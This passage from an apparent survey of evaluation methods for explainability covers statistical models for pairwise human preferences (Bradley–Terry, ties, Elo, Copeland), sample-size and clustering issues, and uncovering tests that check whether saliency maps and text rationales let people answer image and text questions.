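The second puts them $\ln(2762/1213) \approx 0.82$ above GPT-4, so GPT-4's strength should be about 0.73. GPT-4 should therefore beat ECII in $1/(1+e^{-0.73})$, or about 67.5%, of comparisons. This prediction uses no direct comparisons between the two.

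Judges actually chose GPT-4's list over ECII's 2,514 times to 1,461, or 63% of the time. The model's prediction has the right direction but is off by about four percentage points. Fitting the model to all three results at once spreads the error among them, giving 81% for human over ECII (observed 83%), 71% for human over GPT-4 (observed 69%) and 64% for GPT-4 over ECII (observed 63%). The model has only two free parameters to describe three win rates, so it generally can't match all three exactly. Pooling 45 different contests may also have contributed to the misfit. Log-odds don't average the way percentages do, so the totals can depart from the model even if it holds within every contest.

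Researchers can also use the model to link studies that share at least one method. An earlier study by Widmer, Hitzler and colleagues used the same photographs to compare human lists, ECII's lists and semi-random lists. Because both studies include human lists and ECII's, researchers could put semi-random lists and GPT-4's on one scale, although no judge compared them. The link is a little imprecise because judges preferred the human lists to ECII's 87% of the time in the earlier study and 83% in the later one, which correspond to gaps of 1.90 and 1.56 on the log-odds scale.

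### Ties in the model

The standard Bradley–Terry model has no room for a tie. Roger Davidson added one in 1970, with a parameter $\nu$ for how readily judges declare ties. In the form that *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses, the chances of a win for $i$, a win for $j$ and a tie stand in the proportions

$$\pi_i \;:\; \pi_j \;:\; \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$$

The probability of each outcome is its term divided by the sum of all three. Ties are most likely between equally strong methods, where their probability is $\nu/(2+\nu)$. If $\nu$ is zero, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. An older alternative, by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper, assumes that judges declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below a threshold.

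When ties are rare, modelling them changes little. Cattelan gives the example of 303 Vienna students who said where they would rather study abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Counting each tie as half a win for each city gives London an estimated 66% chance of being preferred to Paris. A model that includes ties as a third outcome gives London 61%, Paris 28% and no preference 11%, and the ranking of the six universities in the study stays the same.

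Tilli and Vu had far more ties, 473 in 1,080 comparisons, or 44%. They report a tie parameter of 0.45 but don't write out their formula. This is very likely the logarithm of $\nu$, which would make $\nu$ 1.57 and give evenly matched methods a 44% chance of tying, almost exactly the observed rate. If 0.45 were $\nu$ itself, evenly matched methods would tie only 18% of the time.

The reported strengths are harder to reconcile with the counts. Each method took part in 720 comparisons, so each pair of methods was compared 360 times. Because the design is balanced, Davidson's formula can be refitted from the published totals alone, and the last column shows the result.

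| Method | Won | Tied | Lost | Win rate without ties (%) | Published strength | Refitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMLE | 226 | 339 | 155 | 59 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| SIMPLE | 200 | 257 | 263 | 43 | −0.07 | −0.21 |
| IMLE | 181 | 350 | 189 | 49 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

AIMLE comes first either way, but Tilli and Vu put SIMPLE second, although it lost many more comparisons than it won and IMLE won almost as many as it lost. They gave ties a weight of one sixth to keep them from dominating, but didn't say how the weight entered the calculation. Adding a sixth of each method's ties to its wins and ignoring its losses reproduces the published order, with totals of 283 for AIMLE, 243 for SIMPLE and 239 for IMLE. Adding the same share of ties to both wins and losses, or dropping ties altogether, puts IMLE second.

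Which method comes second affects what Tilli and Vu concluded about whether two automatic measures could replace human judges. One measure checks whether the selected objects include the answer, and the other counts how many words of the question they include. Both rank the methods AIMLE, SIMPLE, IMLE, and the study reports a rank correlation of 1.0 with human preferences. With IMLE second in the human ranking, the correlation drops to 0.5. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because three methods would match a given order by chance one time in six.

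### Elo ratings and Copeland scores

Elo ratings come from chess and use the same logistic curve on a different scale, on which one unit of log-odds is about 174 points. The human lists' lead of 1.56 over ECII would be about 270 Elo points. The difference is in how the ratings come about. Elo updates them after every comparison. In the version that Haak and Schaer (2025) describe in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, every item starts at 1,500, and the expected score of item 1 against item 2 is

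$$E_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}$$

The new rating is $R_1 + 32(S_1 - E_1)$, where $S_1$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Beating a higher-rated opponent therefore earns more points than beating a lower-rated one.

Elo scores depend on the order of the comparisons. Suppose method A wins its first ten comparisons with method B and loses the next ten. The Bradley–Terry model gives them equal scores. Elo puts B about 130 points ahead, which means B is expected to win 68% of future comparisons. Reversing the order of the twenty choices would put A ahead instead. Recent games deserve more weight in chess because players improve and decline, but a fixed set of explanations doesn't change during a study, so the order in which judges see them shouldn't affect the scores.

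Elo's advantage is that researchers have current ratings throughout the study and can use them to choose the next pair, so that judges spend their time on close contests. Researchers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to the same data at the end, which produced more accurate rankings than Elo in every setting Haak and Schaer simulated. Zhao and colleagues call their published scores Elo ratings but calculate them by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once.

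Copeland's cruder method counts how many opponents each explanation method beats in a head-to-head majority vote. In Barua and colleagues' study, the human lists score 2, GPT-4's score 1 and ECII's score 0. ConSim, a test in which language models replace the judges, also ranks explanation methods this way. The count requires no assumption about logistic curves, and one lopsided result can't distort it. But a 51% majority counts as much as an 83% one, so a few votes in a close contest can change a method's rank.

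### When preferences go in a circle

Sometimes no ranking matches all of the group's pairwise choices, even when each judge is consistent. Suppose three judges compare explanations A, B and C. The first judge's order of preference is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

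Cattelan notes that a single judge can also produce a cycle when the options differ in several respects and different respects stand out in different pairs. A judge might prefer A to B because A is clearer, B to C because B is more detailed, and C to A because C avoids a mistake in A that is noticeable only when the two are side by side.

Every method discussed so far will still return numbers for such data. The Bradley–Terry model gives A, B and C equal strengths and predicts 50% for each pairing, although the majority was two to one every time. Copeland's method gives each one win. A reader who sees only these scores would think that judges had no preferences. Fang and colleagues compare this pattern to rock, paper, scissors, where no set of scores can reproduce the outcomes. Researchers can guard against this misreading by publishing the win rate for every pairing and checking how far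 the fitted model's predictions are from those rates.

Barua and colleagues published the votes for each of their 45 pairs of photograph groups, and the majority preferences don't form a cycle for any pair. If coin tosses had decided every majority, about a quarter of the pairs would have had one. For these explanations at least, a ranking fairly describes the judges' preferences.

### Why 3,975 votes are worth about 190

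The sign test and the simplest Bradley–Terry fit assume that every choice is independent. Choices by the same judge are not independent, because the judge may always prefer short lists or click on the left. Choices about the same item are not independent either, because nearly everyone who sees a bad explanation chooses the other one.

The effect can be very large. GPT-4's list beat ECII's by 88 votes to 2 for telling creeks from basements, but lost by 79 to 11 for telling hotel rooms from cockpits. GPT-4 won 31 of the 45 items, lost 12 and drew 2. Treating all 3,975 choices as independent gives its 63% win rate a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 65%. Treating each item's win rate as a single observation widens the interval to about 56% to 70%. GPT-4 is still ahead, but the interval is more than four times as wide, about what 190 independent choices would give.

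The narrow interval applies only to these 45 items, and the wide one applies to items of this kind in general, which are normally what a researcher wants to know about. Barua and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed at least 89 judgments per comparison, and planned for 100. More judges would hardly have narrowed the wide interval. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would have fallen only from 3.5 percentage points to 3.4, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the differences between items.

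The bootstrap, a common way to measure uncertainty, draws many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result for each one. *WorldBench* (2026) used it on 360 comparisons by 12 volunteers, who judged which of two sets of test images was more varied. It resampled the comparisons individually, as if 360 different people had each made one. Because each volunteer made 30 on average, the resulting uncertainty intervals are probably too narrow.

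To account for variation among both judges and items, the computer should draw whole judges and whole items at random with replacement, taking as many of each as the study had. Some will be drawn more than once and others not at all. Each vote counts as many times as its judge was drawn multiplied by the number of times its item was drawn, so the vote of a judge drawn twice on an item drawn three times counts six times. The computer then recalculates the win rate or refits the strengths. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval, which tends to be slightly too wide. The procedure needs a reasonable number of both judges and items, and three judges are too few.

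Rankings need the same care. In the *ShapBPT* (2026) study, 20 students ranked four heat maps of the same image, shown side by side, from most to least helpful. Each ranking implies six pairwise choices, but counting them as six separate votes would overstate the evidence because they all come from one person looking at one image. The researchers call their study small and preliminary.

Some ranking models account for differences between judges. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a version of Bradley–Terry that estimates each judge's reliability along with the items' strengths, and gives careless judges less weight. At least two of its authors worked for a company that sells such rankings. The method helps against random clicking, but it does not reliably distinguish a careless judge from a careful one whose taste differs from the majority's.

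### How many items a study needs

Small preferences take a surprising amount of data to detect. Suppose the true preference is $p$, every item gets one judgment, and researchers want an 80% chance of a significant result. The number of items with a winner must be about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

This comes to 47 items for a preference of 70%, about 190 for 60%, and about 780 for 55%. A study with 200 items would miss a 55% preference more than two-thirds of the time. WA's lead over MCB was close to 55%, so its lack of significance in Rajani's study is not evidence that the two kinds of map were equally good.

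Ties further raise the number of comparisons needed. If judges declare ties as often as they did in Tilli and Vu's study, getting 780 decisive comparisons requires almost 1,400 in total.

Collecting several judgments per item also raises the number of judgments needed, though it reduces the number of items. If $m$ judges see each item, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judges' choices on one item, researchers need $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many judgments. In the comparison of GPT-4 with ECII, $\rho$ was about 0.23. At that value, detecting a 55% preference takes about 780 judgments with one judge per item, or 1,140 judgments on 380 items with three. With 88 judges per item, roughly the number in that study, it takes about 16,000 judgments on 185 items. When items are easy to make, as heat maps usually are, adding items is better than adding judges. It still helps to have several judges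 for a few items, so that researchers can measure how much the judges agree.

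## Revealing an image in the order the explanation ranks it

In an uncovering test, judges answer a question about an image while seeing only the parts that the heat map ranks highest. Unlike a vote between two explanations, this test has a right answer. The map does well if judges can answer after seeing only a little of the image.

### Peekaboom

The design comes from an online game that von Ahn, Liu and Blum describe in *Peekaboom* (2006). They built it so that people would mark where objects are in photographs as a side effect of playing. Programs that recognise objects learn from such marked photographs, which were scarce in 2005.

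Two strangers play together. Boom sees a photograph and a word, such as "cow", while Peek starts with a blank screen. Each time Boom clicks, Peek sees a circle of the photograph with a radius of 20 pixels. Peek types guesses, and Boom can signal whether they are hot or cold. When Peek guesses the word, both players earn 50 points, swap roles and move to another photograph. A session lasts four minutes, so a pair that spends time on irrelevant parts of the picture gets through fewer words. If the photograph shows a car and a dog and the word is "dog", Boom will click on the dog, typically on its face before its legs.

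In the first month, 14,153 people completed 1,122,998 successful rounds. To check the data, von Ahn and colleagues drew boxes around the areas that at least two players had revealed in 50 photographs and compared them with boxes that volunteers had drawn around the same objects. The average overlap was 0.754, where 1 is a perfect match.

According to von Ahn and colleagues, the area that Boom has revealed when Peek guesses the word is "precisely enough" to guess it. This slightly overstates the case, because Peek may have needed less and been slow to type, and Boom could also help by pressing a hint button or making a spot on the picture ripple. But if a heat map takes Boom's place and reveals pixels in order of their weight, without hints, the amount of the picture that Peek needs measures how good the map is. Researchers have also applied the idea to text by showing people only the words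 that an explanation selects. They have also recorded where people look by having them sharpen parts of a blurred photograph.

### One third, two thirds, everything

In Rajani and Mooney's uncovering test, judges saw a question, a partly uncovered photograph and a list of possible answers from the VQA dataset. Each list has 18 entries, according to *VQA* (2015), the paper that introduced the dataset. They include the most common answer from people who saw the photograph, plausible wrong answers from people who did not see it, and the ten most popular answers in the dataset, such as "yes", "2" and "white". Random answers fill the remaining places.

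The first image showed the top third of the highlighted pixels by weight, the second showed the top two thirds, and the last showed all of them. Pixels with a weight of zero stayed hidden. Workers picked an answer or "cannot decide", and then named the first of the three images that had been enough to choose an answer. As in the comparison test, three workers judged each of 200 image-question pairs and the majority decided. The workers agreed 79% of the time, compared with 88% in the comparison test.

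The scores below are the percentages of cases in which judges had seen enough by a given step and picked the correct answer. PWA is the ensemble's map after subtracting the maps of disagreeing systems, and WA is the ensemble's map without that subtraction.

| Heat map | One third (%) | Two thirds (%) | Whole highlighted area (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWA | 29 | 35 | 69 |
| WA | 17 | 28 | 64 |
| MCB | 11 | 20 | 46 |
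| LSTM | 10 | 22 | 42 |
| HieCoAtt | 9 | 19 | 38 |

The ensemble's lead looks larger than in the comparison test, but some of the single systems' maps were probably at a disadvantage. In the comparison test, both maps had to explain the same answer. For the uncovering test, Rajani reports scores for all the systems on the same questions, apparently including systems that had answered differently from the ensemble. If a system answered that a hydrant was white, its map may be poor evidence that the hydrant is red.

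The cases in which only one system agreed with the ensemble support this suspicion. In these cases, the PWA map is a trimmed copy of that system's map, so judges should do at least as well with the original, which shows everything the copy does and more. But PWA scored 70% in these cases and the single systems scored between 39% and 48%, which is hard to explain unless many of the single systems' maps were for other answers.

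This problem does not arise in cases where all three systems agreed with the ensemble. In those cases, WA scored 64%, compared with 44% for MCB, 37% for LSTM and 31% for HieCoAtt. Even with the whole highlighted area in view, judges could not decide in 17% of cases with WA's map and in 42 to 51% with the single systems' maps. Combining maps therefore made the questions easier to answer, though this could be only because the combined maps showed more of the photograph.

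### Why large heat maps have an advantage

Suppose one map highlights 60% of a photograph and another highlights 15%. A third of the highlighted area is then 20% of the photograph for the first map and 5% for the second. At the last step, judges see four times as much of the photograph with the first map, and may answer correctly just because they can see more. A system could score highly by highlighting nearly everything.

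Rajani acknowledges this drawback and also ran a version that revealed a quarter, then half, then three quarters of the whole image, so judges saw the same number of pixels with every map. If a map had too few highlighted pixels to fill the quota, the software added random pixels from the rest of the photograph, and these looked like snow. Sometimes the first quarter already included the entire highlighted area.

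| Heat map | Quarter of the image (%) | Half of the image (%) | Three quarters of the image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWA | 23 | 38 | 76 |
| WA | 21 | 34 | 71 |
| MCB | 12 | 25 | 64 |
| LSTM | 10 | 24 | 65 |
| HieCoAtt | 10 | 23 | 57 |

At the last step, PWA's lead over the best single system fell from 23 percentage points to 11, and WA's fell from 18 to 6. Every map's final score rose, and the single systems' scores rose most. We would expect this if three quarters of a photograph is often enough to answer the question, whatever the map highlights. The scores depend more on the map when only a quarter of the image is revealed, and at that step the ensemble's maps still did about twice as well as the others.

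With fractions of the highlighted area, PWA was significantly better than all three single systems, and WA was not significantly better than any. But with fractions of the whole image, no lead was significant. The thesis describes several of these results, which missed the significance threshold, as "trends towards statistical significance". PWA and WA did not differ significantly in either version.

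The remaining lead may still be real, even though it wasn't statistically significant. If each percentage is based on 200 independent pairs, a standard test for comparing two proportions gives a *p*-value of about 0.02 for 76% against 65%. Rajani used pairwise t-tests, which may have had less power if they compared averages of a few batches, as they did in the comparison test. The corrected result suggests a moderate lead of uncertain size.

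### From three steps to a curve

Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, based their test directly on Peekaboom, with a worker as Peek and a heat map in place of Boom. The worker first saw the 5% of an image's pixels with the highest weights, then chose from the correct label, several random wrong labels and "I don't know". After a wrong answer or "I don't know", the software revealed more of the image, in steps such as 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 75%. It moved on to another image when the worker chose the correct label or had seen the whole picture.

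The heat maps explained the answers of ResNet50, a network that classifies images. Lu and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with three other ways of making a map:

- Vanilla gradient, which measures how much the network's output changes when a pixel changes slightly.
- SmoothGrad, which averages that measurement over several copies of the image with random noise added.
- Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels through the network's active units and tends to pick out edges.

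They also revealed pixels in random order, as a baseline for how well people score when the order carries no information. Rajani's test lacks this baseline.

The images showed 30 kinds of food and 95 kinds of animal, with ten images of each. Each image could be revealed in five orders, which made 6,250 combinations of image and order, and workers judged each combination ten times. About 3,200 people took part, each judging 20 combinations for $0.50 or 40 yen. At the dollar rate, the experiment would have cost about $1,560 in wages.

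Plotting the share of correct answers against the share of the image revealed gives an accuracy–exposure curve. A good map produces a curve that rises early. To reduce it to one number, Lu and colleagues took the area underneath:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{1}{2}(r_i - r_{i-1})(a_i + a_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the exposure at step $i$, from 0 for a blank screen to 1 for the whole image, and $a_i$ is the accuracy at that step. Each term is the area under the curve between two neighbouring steps.

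Rajani's scores for fractions of the whole image can serve as an example. They cover exposures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so we have to assume the two ends, say 0 for a blank screen and 1 for the whole photograph. For PWA, the area is

$$0.25\left(\frac{0+0.23}{2}+\frac{0.23+0.38}{2}+\frac{0.38+0.76}{2}+\frac{0.76+1}{2}\right) \approx 0.47$$

For LSTM, with accuracies of 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65, the same calculation gives about 0.37. Assuming perfect accuracy at the end is too generous, since people who saw the whole photograph in the *VQA* study gave the dataset's answer only 83% of the time. However, the difference between the two maps stays at about 0.095 for any assumed final accuracy that is the same for both.

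If the curve counts everyone who has succeeded by the time a given share of the image is visible, and everyone succeeds in the end, the area under it is roughly one minus the average share that people needed. Lu and colleagues' judges would then have needed about 25% of an animal picture with Grad-CAM (area 0.752) and about 65% with random pixels (area 0.354).

A single area may not show at which exposures the maps differ. A rising curve gets more than half of its area (about 78% in the PWA example) from exposures above 50%, where most of the picture is visible and the order of revealing matters less. Biessmann and Refiano (2019), in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, used mostly low exposures. They asked 62 people whether a face looked happy or angry with 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, 26, 34, 45 and then 60% of the pixels visible. The three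 kinds of map differed most at around 15%. Above 45%, people recognised the expression reliably with all three.

The best fractions of the image to reveal depend on the task. With a quarter of the photograph visible, Rajani's judges had answered at most 23% of the questions, so she would have learned little from showing less than 15%. Researchers can run a short pilot to find the range in which scores change, and can publish the curve alongside the area under it.

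### People and automated tests rank the maps differently

Lu and colleagues also scored the maps with four automated tests that use a network instead of human judges. Keep and Evaluate (KAE), the closest to the human test, hides the lowest-ranked pixels and checks how well the network still classifies the images. Remove and Evaluate (ROAE) hides the highest-ranked pixels instead. Keep and Retrain (KAR) and Remove and Retrain (ROAR) make the same changes to the training images, train a new network on them and test it on unaltered images.

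In the table, a larger area is better for the human results, KAE and KAR. A smaller area is better for ROAE and ROAR, because removing important pixels should reduce performance more. The numbers in brackets are ranks.

| Images | Test | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Vanilla gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | People | 0.639 (1) | 0.469 (2) | 0.425 (3) | 0.396 (4) | 0.334 (5) |
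| Food | KAE | 0.669 (1) | 0.340 (2) | 0.265 (4) | 0.316 (3) | 0.136 (5) |
| Food | KAR | 0.667 (1) | 0.494 (3) | 0.478 (4) | 0.570 (2) | 0.340 (5) |
| Food | ROAE | 0.159 (5) | 0.060 (1) | 0.072 (2) | 0.087 (3) | 0.140 (4) |
| Food | ROAR | 0.211 (2) | 0.140 (1) | 0.258 (3) | 0.346 (4) | 0.366 (5) |
| Animals | People | 0.752 (1) | 0.696 (2) | 0.592 (4) | 0.608 (3) | 0.354 (5) |
| Animals | KAE | 0.619 (1) | 0.311 (3) | 0.294 (4) | 0.354 (2) | 0.137 (5) |
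| Animals | KAR | 0.627 (1) | 0.456 (3) | 0.445 (4) | 0.515 (2) | 0.365 (5) |
| Animals | ROAE | 0.115 (4) | 0.048 (1) | 0.054 (2) | 0.059 (3) | 0.137 (5) |
| Animals | ROAR | 0.142 (2) | 0.088 (1) | 0.194 (3) | 0.200 (4) | 0.385 (5) |

No automated test reproduced the human ranking on either set of images. KAE came closest overall, reversing one pair of methods on each set. ROAE disagreed most, and on the food images it ranked Grad-CAM below random pixels. Lu and colleagues suggest that removing many pixels in ROAE amounts to adding noise, which is known to confuse networks. If so, a map whose top pixels are scattered across the image may do well in ROAE even if those pixels are not especially important.

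With people, scattering has the opposite effect. Grad-CAM's maps start as a coarse grid, 7 by 7 cells for this network, so its top 5% of pixels form connected patches, and one patch can show most of a cat's face. The gradient methods scatter the same number of pixels across the picture as dots. Lu and colleagues think this probably explains Grad-CAM's success. Its score therefore reflects the shape of its maps as well as the evidence they select. To separate the two, researchers could average every method's weights over the same coarse grid before revealing any pixels.

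The human ranking was stable when Lu and colleagues recalculated it with fewer judgments, down to an average of 0.3 per combination, so that most combinations had none. The only change was that SmoothGrad and vanilla gradient, whose areas on animals were nearly equal, swapped places. A study with many images can evidently be done with few judges for each.

People can take the removal test too. In *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021), 154 participants saw 96 pictures of faces with the highlighted areas hidden and said whether the person was male or female, or happy or sad. A map scored better the more wrong answers it caused, and the study's own method caused the most. This measures whether people need the highlighted evidence, whereas the uncovering test measures whether that evidence is enough. Hiding more of a face makes any question about it harder, so a removal test also needs maps that cover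 equal areas.

### Scoring the model's answer

Lu and colleagues, like Rajani, counted a judge's answer as a success if it was correct, whether or not it matched the model's. If ResNet50 had mistaken pancakes for an omelette, the software would have marked a judge who also answered "omelette" as wrong.

Biessmann and Refiano's study shows that people can do well with a model's explanations even when the model itself does poorly. Their network labelled about 59% of the faces in the dataset correctly, slightly less than the 61% (69 of 114) that always answering "happy" would have achieved. Yet people who saw the pixels that the network's heat maps ranked highest read the expressions well, and did better with some maps than with others. Their accuracy is evidence that the maps revealed informative parts of a face, but it is hardly evidence that the network understood those parts.

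The remedy is to score agreement with the model's answer and to report separately the cases where the model was wrong. The model's answer must also be among the options. The VQA lists always include the correct answer, but a model's wrong answer may be there only by chance.

When the model is wrong, the scores at low exposure are more useful than the total area under the curve, because agreement with the model should peak early and then fall. In Rajani's tennis example, a judge who sees only a foot and some ground may guess "baseball", as the model did, but will switch to "tennis" once the racket appears.

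An easier solution is to use only images that the model gets right. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) did this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. Their uncovering test had four participants and used 100 pictures that their networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The two scoring rules then give the same result, but the test can no longer be used to check whether the maps explain errors.

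### Guessing without the picture

Judges can sometimes answer a question without seeing the image. In *VQA*, people who tried this were right 40.8% of the time overall and 67.6% of the time on yes-or-no questions. One of the paper's examples is the colour of a fire hydrant, which many people would guess is red.

That 40.8% is close to the 38 to 46% that judges reached in Rajani's test when they saw everything a single system's map highlighted. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because her judges chose from a list and could decline to answer, while the people in the *VQA* study wrote their own answers. The plausible wrong answers on the list also make guessing harder. But without a baseline from her own test, we can't tell how much of a score of 42% is due to the map.

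Multiple choice does not prevent guessing either. *Visual7W* (2015), another dataset of questions about images, has four options per question. People who couldn't see the image chose correctly 35.3% of the time overall and 43.9% on "why" questions, compared with 25% by chance.

Researchers can measure how well people answer without the image by giving a separate group only the question and the options. This group's score belongs at the start of the accuracy–exposure curve, where the worked example had to assume zero. Researchers can also leave out the questions this group usually gets right. The group needs the same "cannot decide" button as the other judges, or it will guess more often than they do.

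A second baseline is to reveal pixels in random order, as in Lu and colleagues' test, which shows how much people can work out from a given number of pixels without the explanation's ranking. In the version of Rajani's test that revealed three quarters of the photograph, this baseline would have shown how much of LSTM's 65% came from the heat map.

### Hindsight and repeated looks

Rajani's judges gave one answer for the set of three images and then named the first image that had been enough for them to answer. Once they had recognised a bear in the third image, they could probably see it in the first, where it had looked like a brown patch. This hindsight would raise the scores for one third and two thirds of the highlighted area, but not for the whole area.

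The solution is to record an answer at every step before revealing more, as both Lu and colleagues and Biessmann and Refiano did. But Lu and colleagues' software kept revealing more after a wrong answer, which told judges to try another option. With four options, a judge who clicked them one after another without looking would hit the correct label by the fourth step, at 20% exposure, and the area would be about 0.90, better than Grad-CAM's. The low areas for random pixels show that few judges can have done this. Still, it would be safer to give no feedback and show every judge the same number of steps.

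Seeing an image more than once causes a similar problem. Each of Biessmann and Refiano's participants saw every face with all three kinds of map. By the end of the first series they had seen 60% of the face, and could recognise it earlier in the other two. Because the order was random, this favoured no method, but it probably made the methods look more alike. Showing the different maps of an image to different judges would avoid this. Carter and colleagues addressed another part of the problem by showing all 100 pictures at 5% exposure before showing any at 30%, so people never watched a single picture fill in. In the strictest design, each judge sees an image at only one level of exposure, but this requires several times as many judges.

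### Evidence that people cannot read

A faithful map can fail the test because the model uses evidence that means little to people. Carter and colleagues studied networks that classify small photographs into ten categories. To find the pixels that mattered most to each network's answer, they repeatedly removed the pixels whose loss reduced its confidence least, until 5% were left. With only these pixels, the networks were still right 92 to 95% of the time, about as often as with the full photographs. The four people in the uncovering test were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

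Larger photographs gave similar results. In one picture of a pizza, the pixels that were enough for the network lay mostly on the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they lay in the sky. A map that highlights the sky would fail an uncovering test, even though an engineer would want to see it. But a network's ability to answer from a few pixels doesn't prove that it used only those pixels when given the whole photograph.

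A map can also pass the test without being faithful, because tracing an object's edges helps people recognise it whether or not the network relies on those edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, which destroys what it has learned. Vanilla gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should, but Guided Backpropagation's did not, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised. Lu and colleagues' judges nevertheless ranked Guided Backpropagation second on both sets of images, and Biessmann and Refiano's participants did best with it.

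Researchers can find both kinds of failure by showing the same partly uncovered images to the model and to people, and comparing the results image by image.

| | Judges reach the model's answer | Judges don't reach it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model keeps its answer** | The evidence is enough for both | The model can use something that people can't read |
| **Model changes its answer** | The evidence is enough for people but not for the model | The evidence is enough for neither |

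Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, also compared people with the network, but they ranked the methods instead of sorting images into the four groups. Guided Backpropagation ranked first and vanilla gradient last when judged by people's accuracy. No method was clearly best when judged by the network's performance on the same partly hidden faces, and vanilla gradient sometimes came first. The network classified whole faces poorly, so a comparison with a better one would be more informative.

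In the model's half of the comparison, a mostly blank photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may change its answer because of the blank areas rather than because it lacks evidence. Filling the hidden parts with a blurred copy of the photograph, or retraining the network on partly hidden images as KAR does, reduces this problem, though the retrained network is not the one the map explains. Randomizing the network's weights requires no human judges and can be done first. If a method's maps look the same afterwards, a high score from people is no evidence of what the network learned.

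## Answering from a text explanation alone

Researchers can also run the uncovering test on text by showing judges only an extracted rationale and asking for the answer. For a film review, the judge reads a few phrases, decides whether the reviewer liked the film, and rates their own confidence. Accuracy measures whether the selected words are enough for a reader. The confidence rating is meant to help distinguish understanding from lucky guesses, which are a concern because many of these tasks have only two possible answers.

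Removing words can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and leaving a gap as long as the removed text reveals how much is missing. Hiding words also breaks the grammar that connected the remaining ones, so a judge may struggle with a rationale even when it contains all the right evidence.

### Readers in the classifier's place

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020) introduced a system called FRESH. One network scores the words of a document for importance, a simple rule keeps the highest-scoring ones, and a separate classifier answers from those words alone. In the human study, people answered from those words instead of the classifier.

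The test items came from two datasets, with 100 drawn at random from each. Movies contains long film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. MultiRC contains passages with a question and a proposed answer, and the task is to say whether that answer is true or false. Each item had four kinds of rationale. People had marked the first kind when the datasets were made, and FRESH selected the second. The third came from a 2016 system by Tao Lei and colleagues, which learns to select text and to classify at the same time. The fourth was random text. The machine and random rationales came in two forms, as one unbroken passage and as scattered words, and covered about 30% of a review or 20% of a MultiRC passage.

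Three workers on Mechanical Turk saw each rationale. They each chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and rated how easy the text was to read from 1 to 5. The majority label counted as their answer.

| Rationale | Movies: correct (%) | Movies: confidence | Movies: readability | MultiRC: correct (%) | MultiRC: confidence | MultiRC: readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 99 | 3.44 | 3.82 | 87 | 3.50 | 4.16 |
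| FRESH, one passage | 92 | 3.31 | 3.88 | 69 | 2.78 | 3.68 |
| FRESH, scattered | 87 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 65 | 2.60 | 2.50 |
| Lei, one passage | 88 | 3.39 | 4.17 | 57 | 2.90 | 3.63 |
| Lei, scattered | 84 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 66 | 2.45 | 2.19 |
| Random, one passage | 84 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 65 | 2.85 | 3.49 |
| Random, scattered | 65 | 2.09 | 2.07 | 58 | 2.56 | 2.39 |

Judges did better with FRESH's rationales than with random text of the same form in all four comparisons, but only one of the differences is clearly not due to chance. On film reviews, judges scored 87% with rationales made of scattered words and 65% with random words, a gap far too large to be luck. With unbroken passages, they scored 92% and 84%, and a standard comparison of two proportions gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. On MultiRC, neither difference is close to significant.

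Random passages did well on Movies because they were long. The reviews average 728 words, so 30% of one is more than 200 words, and that many in a row will usually include the reviewer's opinion. Without the random passages for comparison, FRESH's 92% would have looked much more impressive.

On MultiRC, judges who read Lei and colleagues' unbroken passages did only as well as if they had always given the more common label, which makes up 57% of the test set. Yet they were slightly more confident than the judges who read FRESH's passages, who were right 69% of the time. On this dataset, every kind of machine-selected or random passage scored higher on confidence and readability than every kind of scattered text, but accuracy followed no such pattern. People apparently felt surer of their answer when the text read smoothly, so a confidence rating is a poor check on whether they understood the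 evidence.

People can also answer some MultiRC questions without the passage. For example, they can use everyday experience to reject "It is exactly the same" as the answer to a question about the only difference between a reflection in a mirror and the actual image. Jain and colleagues did not include a group that saw only the question and the proposed answer, which would have provided a no-explanation baseline.

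Another weakness is that judges may have seen a similar passage before. The instructions told them to use only the information in the current one, but people cannot deliberately forget what they have read, so repeated looks are as much of a problem here as they are with images.

### How much text a reader needs

People who build systems that select rationales usually look for the shortest selection of text that still lets the model answer, because they expect short rationales to be easier to understand. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tests this assumption. Shen and colleagues built a system called LimitedInk, whose rationales can have any length the user chooses, and designed their study so that nobody saw a review twice.

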